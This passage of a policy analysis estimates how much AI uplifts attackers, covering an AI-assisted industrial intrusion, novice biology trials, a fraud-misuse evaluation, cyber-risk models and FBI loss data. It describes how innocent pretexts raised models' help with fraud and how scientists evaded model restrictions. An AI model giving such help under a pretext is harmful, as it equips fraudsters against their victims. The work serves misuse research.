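The immediate obstacle was a password. Dragos doesn't explain why the guesses failed, but presumably the utility had replaced the default password with one that was hard to guess. If a guess had worked, the attacker would have reached software for monitoring and controlling equipment, but would still have had to work out how to do damage with it. Claude might have helped with that, but this attack didn't get far enough to show whether it could.

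The AI did help earlier in the attack, when an attacker who knew nothing about industrial systems found one within hours. If this happens often, utilities will face more attempts from people who previously wouldn't have recognised such a system. Even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, a utility with a weak password is in more danger when more people find its login page.

Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends such monitoring in its account. Still, it plays down the more alarming interpretation, since it found no new techniques and says that it hasn't seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in real attacks. AI also wasn't necessary for every break-in, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers broke into several of the campaign's other victims manually.

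Anthropic's 2026 account also describes a weapons group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. The group needed a working rocket rather than a profit, but it could try again after a failure, which a lone terrorist often can't.

### Novices in a laboratory

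People worry most about biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. AI systems already do well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an AI that answers questions well may not be able to help a beginner do the practical work.

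Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks, ranging from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

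Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five in the internet group. The table also includes an estimate for a typical task, which the researchers calculated afterwards by pooling all the results, and results from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate trial in which novices worked only at a computer.

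| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks | about 17% | about 5% | 4.16 times the odds | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The intervals show roughly which effects are compatible with the data. In the first row, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. (The first two upper limits are the same by coincidence.) In the last row, the effect is clearly positive. The 4.16 refers to the odds of a correct answer, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

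Hong and colleagues designed the laboratory trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

Other results do suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

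### Tacit skill and newer models

The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit skill, which is hard to write down and mostly learned by doing. For example, a cook learns through practice to tell by touch when dough is ready, which reading a recipe doesn't teach. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of an attack is finding information, but much less if it is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel and judgment.

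Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Among other examples, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, though his case is stronger evidence about explosives than about biology.

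The trial gives Jia and colleagues some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original study had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but the new analysis found that many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people had both the materials and the method right in their last attempt.

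Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The lower rate makes the hands-on work look like a severe obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

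A null result (no significant difference) from mid-2025 can't settle how much newer models help. A model that stops giving wrong advice removes one cause of failure, even if it doesn't improve people's manual skill. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. Trial results also lag behind the models. Participants in this trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

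Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build and supply the laboratory and fix some of its failures, and Turner notes that the research doesn't establish that a novice could do dangerous work there.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks hadn't shown that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project. Trained people matter as well as novices, and the five biology cases in Anthropic's 2026 account all involved working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, but the cases show that people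 with the relevant skills want these models enough to evade its restrictions.

### When a few more attackers matter most

A change in the average cost of committing fraud usually matters more than a few extra criminals, because so many people already commit it. Suppose criminals commit a million frauds a year and take $1,000 each time, or $1 billion in total. If AI halves their costs and they commit 10% more frauds as a result, the added harm is $100 million a year.

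For a rare and very severe attack, expected harm is

people able and willing to attack × each one's yearly chance of success × harm per attack

Suppose 100,000 people have the ability to carry out an attack and one in 10,000 of them is willing, leaving ten potential attackers. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year, and a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Halving the cost of an attack doesn't increase that harm if lack of money wasn't holding these ten people back.

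Now suppose AI gives 2,000 more people the same ability. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that long professional training also teaches ethics. If so, people who gain the ability without that training may be more dangerous on average than the first group. If one in 1,000 of them is willing to attack, there are two more potential attackers, and expected harm rises by $2 billion a year. That is a 20% increase in expected harm from a 2% increase in the number of capable people, and it is 20 times the added harm from fraud.

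The chance of an attack in any year would rise only from about 1% to 1.2%, which nobody would see in the statistics, because decades could easily pass without an attack at either rate. A long period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that AI has added no risk of this kind, whereas a few months without a rise in fraud would be strong evidence that AI had not increased it.

The result depends heavily on how capable the newcomers are. If their chance of success is a tenth of the others', the two add $200 million instead of $2 billion. If they can't get the materials, they add nothing, however good the AI's advice. Even specialists find this hard to judge. In a survey that Hong and colleagues cite, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did.

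## How to estimate what AI adds

The forecasts for the novice biology trial were far too high, so expert opinion alone is a weak guide to how much AI helps an attacker. For fraud and hacking, researchers also grade AI models' answers to requests for help with crimes, build mathematical models of whole attacks, and study records of what victims lost. None of this directly measures uplift, but all of it can inform an estimate.

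### Asking models to help with fraud

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how much 14 language models would help a fraudster. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios that the team checked with police and policy experts: a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft.

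Each conversation used 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime: planning, researching targets, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, while the other asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as research for a talk on security. The researchers also varied whether the supposed criminal was someone with few technical skills, someone with more, or an organised group.

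They ran 20,088 evaluations in total. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses on two six-point scales. "Actionability" measures how ready the material was to use in a crime. "Information access" measures how far the response went beyond what experts thought a web search would turn up.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: a refusal or generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
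| 3: a draft that needs work, or well-organised research | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4–6: ready-to-use material or detailed guidance | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 4–6, models without safeguards only | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models give limited help unless the user works hard to get around their safeguards. But the averages understate what a determined fraudster could get, because fraudsters can choose which model to ask. With the innocent pretext, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a predicted actionability score of 1.45, while a small Llama model with its safety training removed scored 3.26. Larger and newer models didn't score consistently higher, so the scores probably reflect how willing a model is to help more than how capable it is.

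A fraudster can also ask many questions. If 5.6% of answers are ready to use and answers are independent, a conversation of 12 prompts has an even chance of producing at least one usable answer. In practice, usable answers will cluster in conversations with models that refuse less often.

The pretext made a large difference, raising actionability by an average of 0.86 points and information access by 1.20. Scores for identity theft changed the most, with information access rising from 1.25, close to outright refusal, to 2.39. The researchers tried only simple jailbreaks, which had almost no effect.

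The test's main weakness is that nobody attempted the same tasks with an ordinary search engine, so the graders relied on experts' sense of what a search would find. The novice biology trials handled this better by giving a control group the internet without AI. But a trial with people takes months, while researchers can repeat an automated test whenever a company releases a model. The automated test is therefore a good way to notice when safeguards weaken, though it can't show how much AI helps a criminal.

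A model can also score high without increasing harm. It might write an excellent plan for a romance scam, but scam compounds already have playbooks, and a beginner with the plan would still need profiles, victims and mule accounts.

A low score can understate the harm, because the prompts asked for advice and materials, whereas workers in the scam compounds mostly use ChatGPT to translate and polish messages. A model that refuses to plan a romance scam may still translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?" for someone running one. The test is therefore more informative about skill-bound crimes than about cost-bound ones, in which the criminal already knows what to do.

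### Which stages of an attack are expensive

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. In each, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hard to get past. They then considered whether AI could reduce the time, effort or expertise a stage takes, or make it easier to repeat against many targets.

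Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Common or important attacks could be given more weight. A large fall in the overall cost would be a warning to defenders that attacks were about to increase.

An average can mislead when one stage limits the rest. Suppose an attack has three stages that cost $60, $30 and $10 per victim, and the $10 pays for a mule account. AI makes the first two stages ten times cheaper, so the total cost per victim falls 81%, from $100 to $19. If the attacker can get only 20 mule accounts a month, they will still have only 20 paying victims a month.

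The analysis of phishing has a similar gap. Rodriguez and colleagues list three bottlenecks: researching the target, preparing the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. They suggest that AI could speed up the research, make emails and websites more convincing, and personalise the attack, but none of these suggestions concerns delivery. Their attack chain also ends with what an intruder does inside the victim's systems, so it leaves out laundering the proceeds.

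The researchers built 50 hacking challenges around the bottlenecks and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12. It solved 40% of those that involved avoiding detection but only 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. The exploitation result is long out of date, given what Mythos has done since, but the evasion result has held up better. Rodriguez and colleagues warned that testers were concentrating on exploits and neglecting evasion, which the Russian-speaking spies in Anthropic's 2026 account had automated.

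A fixed basket also misses attacks that nobody carried out before AI made them cheap, such as the attacks on obscure software that Carlini and colleagues describe. Price indices have the same problem with new products. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket, which would let them add new attacks, but only after those attacks have appeared.

### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further and puts a dollar value on the harm. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoices to a government stealing missile designs. Each multiplies four factors:

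annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The most detailed scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers assume that without AI there would be ten gangs of about ten people, with each gang making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the gang gets through every step, from breaking in to encrypting the files, and the researchers put the chance of that at 6.4%. This gives 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, the annual harm is $102 million.

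Only about a fifth of that harm, or $21 million, is ransom. The researchers assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs $650,000 whether or not the victim pays. An estimate that counted only criminals' income would therefore miss most of the harm, and extra break-ins can do a lot of damage even when few victims pay.

The researchers asked 43 security experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The experts considered increasingly capable AI systems, each defined by the hardest task it could solve in one of two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of competition puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For example, an expert would suppose that a criminal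 gang had an AI that could solve a certain BountyBench task and all easier ones, then estimate the gang's chance of breaking in.

For each factor and each level of ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. That came to 50 sets of estimates per person. The experts then discussed their reasoning online and revised their answers. A computer drew values at random from each expert's ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

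This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the small-business scenario. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. They also had it repeat the small-business scenario, with these results:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
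| A model that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With late-2025 AI, the most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts predicted much larger increases than the imaginary experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimated uplift therefore depends heavily on who answers the questions.

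Late-2025 AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two: ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The researchers are cautious about the reductions. Claude estimated that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some very high values and lowered the average.

The link between hacking problems and crime is weakest when the attack depends on people. Neither set of problems tests social engineering, so the scenario in which an amateur diverts invoices relies on hacking scores. The researchers also used Cybench to estimate whether ransomware victims would pay, and admitted that neither set was ideal for this. Claude's estimate of the most likely payment rate stayed at 30% to 34% however capable the AI was.

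A more basic problem is that simply multiplying the four factors doesn't allow any of them to become a bottleneck. Doubling any one doubles the harm, and raising all four by half multiplies it by about five. In reality, twice as many gangs making twice as many attempts would soon be competing for the same vulnerable companies. The scenarios also leave out new defences and assume that criminals have full access to the AI.

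Experts can allow for a limit by keeping their estimate of a factor low, and some of them raised such limits. They thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation wasn't technical, since one gang, LockBit, had required new affiliates to deposit a bitcoin. Others thought gangs might avoid attacking much more often for fear of attracting attention. The researchers publish each assumption, so a critic can change one and recalculate the total. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right.

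### Thresholds and changing evidence

AI companies have begun to set thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they promise stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that most describe what a model can do, with little evidence about the harm that would follow. For example, one threshold set by the company Magic is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days. Meta's threshold for fraud is closer to a measure of uplift. An AI reaches it only if it can automate a scam from start to finish, including moving the money, for much less than the same services cost on the black market.

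Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which the nine risk models also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. When evidence changes one probability, the calculation updates those connected to it. Suppose analysts estimate a 30% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. A trial then gives a result that is three times as likely if the model has this effect as if it doesn't. Their estimate rises to 56%, which also raises the forecasts of victims and losses.

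The arithmetic is reliable, but the original 30% may be a guess, and a precise-looking answer can hide this. Writing the guess down is still better than making an informal judgment, because analysts can check how much the answer depends on it and replace it when they have data.

### What crime data record

Crime data record real attacks rather than hypothetical ones. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in about a million complaints. The FBI linked 22,000 of the complaints, about 2%, to AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

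Most victims never contact the FBI. In an October 2023 Gallup poll, 8% of American adults said that a scammer had tricked them within the past year into sending money or giving access to a financial account. That would be about 21 million people. The FBI received about 880,000 complaints about internet crime of all kinds that year, or one for every 24 people in Gallup's estimate. Gallup's question also included scams that didn't involve the internet, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

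Surveys reach victims who never file a complaint, but they often measure losses poorly. Florêncio and Herley point out that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling up to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national estimate. One exaggeration or typing error can therefore affect the estimate more than everyone else's answers. People also sometimes report an older loss as if it had happened in the past year.

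*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, tries to get around these problems by combining sources. It reviews 27 estimates of worldwide damage, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then makes its own estimate from a British government survey of businesses, an American academic survey of individuals, and figures for security spending. It estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total includes $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence.

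If the central figure is right, a 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach the level at which some companies say they would consider more safeguards. But the confidence interval is nine times as wide as that rise. Repeating the same surveys every year would cancel some of the error, since a method that overestimates by 50% each time can still show a trend, but GovAI concludes that the data are too poor to detect such an increase directly. The total can also rise without any more crime, because it includes companies' spending on defence, which fear of AI alone could increase.

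A rise in total losses is not enough to blame AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 49% in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT appeared, and by 26% in 2025. AI may have contributed to the 2025 increase, but the 2022 increase shows that criminals had other ways to take more money.

### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI causes

The FBI's $893 million could understate uplift, because many victims can't tell that a criminal used AI. It could also overstate uplift, because some victims may blame AI for a call from a good human impersonator. People who lose a lot may look harder for an explanation, which could be one reason the average loss in these complaints was roughly twice the average for all complaints.

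Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI wouldn't measure what AI adds, because some of those crimes would have happened without it. If a scammer uses ChatGPT to translate messages that a colleague would otherwise have translated, the victim's loss involves AI, but AI didn't cause it. The table applies invented percentages to the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

| Share of losses that involved AI | Share of those that AI caused | Losses that AI caused |
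|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in the complaints | 20% | $0.2 billion |
| 40% | 10% | $0.8 billion |
| 60% | 30% | $3.8 billion |

In the second row, AI is involved in ten times as much crime as the complaints suggest, yet the uplift is close to the FBI's figure. This is a coincidence, but it shows how two large errors can cancel out. A better count of AI's involvement would correct only the first column. To correct the second, researchers need to compare similar gangs with and without AI.

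### A procedure for estimating uplift

These methods are more useful together. Tests of models can suggest how much faster or better a criminal might do one task, attack models show where that task fits in an attack, and crime data can rule out some of the resulting estimates. An analyst can combine them in seven steps.

1. Fix the attacker and that attacker's baseline.
2. Price the whole chain, from reaching victims to spending the money. Include attempts that fail and the wages of people who check the AI's work.
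3. Find the binding limit.
4. Cap growth at that limit. If AI removes it, look for the next one.
5. Allow for saturation and for what defenders will do.
6. Subtract displaced crime, meaning losses that the same people would have suffered from another criminal or another scheme.
7. Check the result against crime data, prices and criminals' known incomes.

The paper on the nine risk models includes a version of the last step. Its ransomware assumptions implied an income of about $210,000 per gang member before costs, which the paper describes as plausible. Scaled up to all ransomware affiliates, the gangs' takings came to $600 million a year, fairly close to Chainalysis's estimate of $813 million for 2024. This agreement can't prove that each assumption is right, because an overestimate of the number of attempts could offset an underestimate of the success rate, but a large mismatch would have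 shown that something was wrong.

### One scam under three limits

A hypothetical crew runs a fake investment scheme. It finds people through social media advertisements, and its ten paid workers together handle 1,000 conversations a month. One person in 100 pays, losing $5,000 on average, so the crew takes in $50,000 a month.

Each conversation costs $10 in wages, $5 in advertising and $5 in other expenses, including accounts that platforms shut down. These costs total $20,000 a month. Launderers keep 15% of the revenue, which leaves the crew $42,500. After costs, the crew's profit is $22,500.

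The crew then gives its ten workers a chatbot. In the middle case, they can handle 5,000 conversations a month, at a cost per conversation of $2 in wages for supervision and 50 cents for the model. This cuts the cost of chat by three quarters, from $10 to $2.50 per conversation, but the cost of the whole chain falls by only 37.5%, from $20 to $12.50.

How much more the crew steals depends on several things that nobody knows precisely, so the estimate needs ranges.

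| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the workers can handle | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the first 1,000 people who pay | 0.8% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Payment rate of additional people, relative to the first 1,000 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of extra losses that is displaced | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The payment rate is low to account for a chatbot that makes mistakes and puts people off. The third row covers both saturation and defence, because the advertisements reach the most promising people first and platforms watch larger campaigns more closely.

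First, suppose staff time was the only limit. In the middle case, ten of the first 1,000 people pay, as before. The other 4,000 pay at a rate of 0.7%, which adds 28 victims and $140,000. If 30% of that money would have gone to other scammers anyway, AI adds $98,000 a month. It adds $15,000 in the low case and $487,000 in the high case.

Now suppose that cash-out is the limit. The crew's mule accounts can receive $75,000 a month before banks freeze them, and the crew can't find more accounts. It can therefore take at most $25,000 a month more than before, however many people the chatbot persuades.

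Finally, suppose the platform lets the crew's advertisements bring in only 1,000 people a month. In the middle case, ten people still pay. The crew needs fewer workers and its profit rises by a third, to $30,000, but victims lose no more than before. In the low case, the crew wouldn't use the chatbot, because it would lose $8,500 in revenue to save about $6,200.

| What is fixed | Low | Middle | High |
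|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delivery nor cash-out | $15,000 | $98,000 | $487,000 |
| Cash-out, at $75,000 a month | $12,500 | $17,500 | $22,500 |
| Delivery, at 1,000 people a month | $0 | $0 | $13,500 |

*Harm that AI adds each month, after subtracting displaced losses*

The high estimate is more than 30 times the low one when neither delivery nor cash-out is fixed, so the quality of the chatbot and the response of defenders matter a lot. When cash-out is fixed, the high estimate is less than double the low one. An analyst who knows that mule accounts are the limit therefore has little reason to run another experiment on how persuasive the chatbot is.

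An analyst who doesn't know what the limit is can give each possibility a probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that delivery is fixed, a 30% chance that cash-out is fixed and a 20% chance that neither is. Using the middle estimates, the expected uplift is about $25,000 a month, half of what the crew was originally stealing. Nearly 80% of that uplift comes from the 20% chance that neither is fixed. A single average would hide this, so it makes sense to report the three cases separately.

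FBI data provide a rough check. With neither fixed, AI adds almost twice the crew's original takings in the middle case. Even if AI caused the whole 26% rise in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, crews responsible for only about 13% of the previous year's losses could have grown that much. The FBI's total includes crimes very different from this one, and changes in reporting affect it too. Still, the data make it hard to believe that most online criminals lacked only staff and all acquired good chatbots that year.

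### From one crew to the whole business

Multiplying one crew's uplift by the number of crews would overstate the total, because crews advertise on the same platforms, recruit from the same pool of potential mules and look for the same sort of victim. One crew might easily triple its advertising, but if 1,000 crews tried, they would bid up ad prices and provoke the platforms into acting. Displacement would also increase, because more of each crew's extra victims would otherwise have paid another crew.

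Total harm could also grow more than the single-crew estimate suggests. When AI raises profits by a third without adding victims, as it does in the middle case with delivery held fixed, more people may want to enter the business. If they bring their own advertising accounts and mules, total harm rises even though no existing crew steals more. An analyst should therefore estimate new entrants separately, along with crimes that didn't exist before AI. The baseline for those crimes is zero, so their growth has to be estimated as an absolute amount rather than a percentage.

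The totals in the worked example rest on invented numbers, and someone else could choose ranges that give almost any answer, but it is easier to test which limit applies. If scammers have more replies than they can answer, labour is probably scarce, and cheap conversations will bring in more victims. If workers sit waiting for replies, delivery is the more likely limit. A shortage of mules should lead to high launderers' fees, like those inside China after its crackdown. Researchers could collect all of this evidence by interviewing scam workers or following prices on Telegram, without knowing whether any particular message came from an AI.
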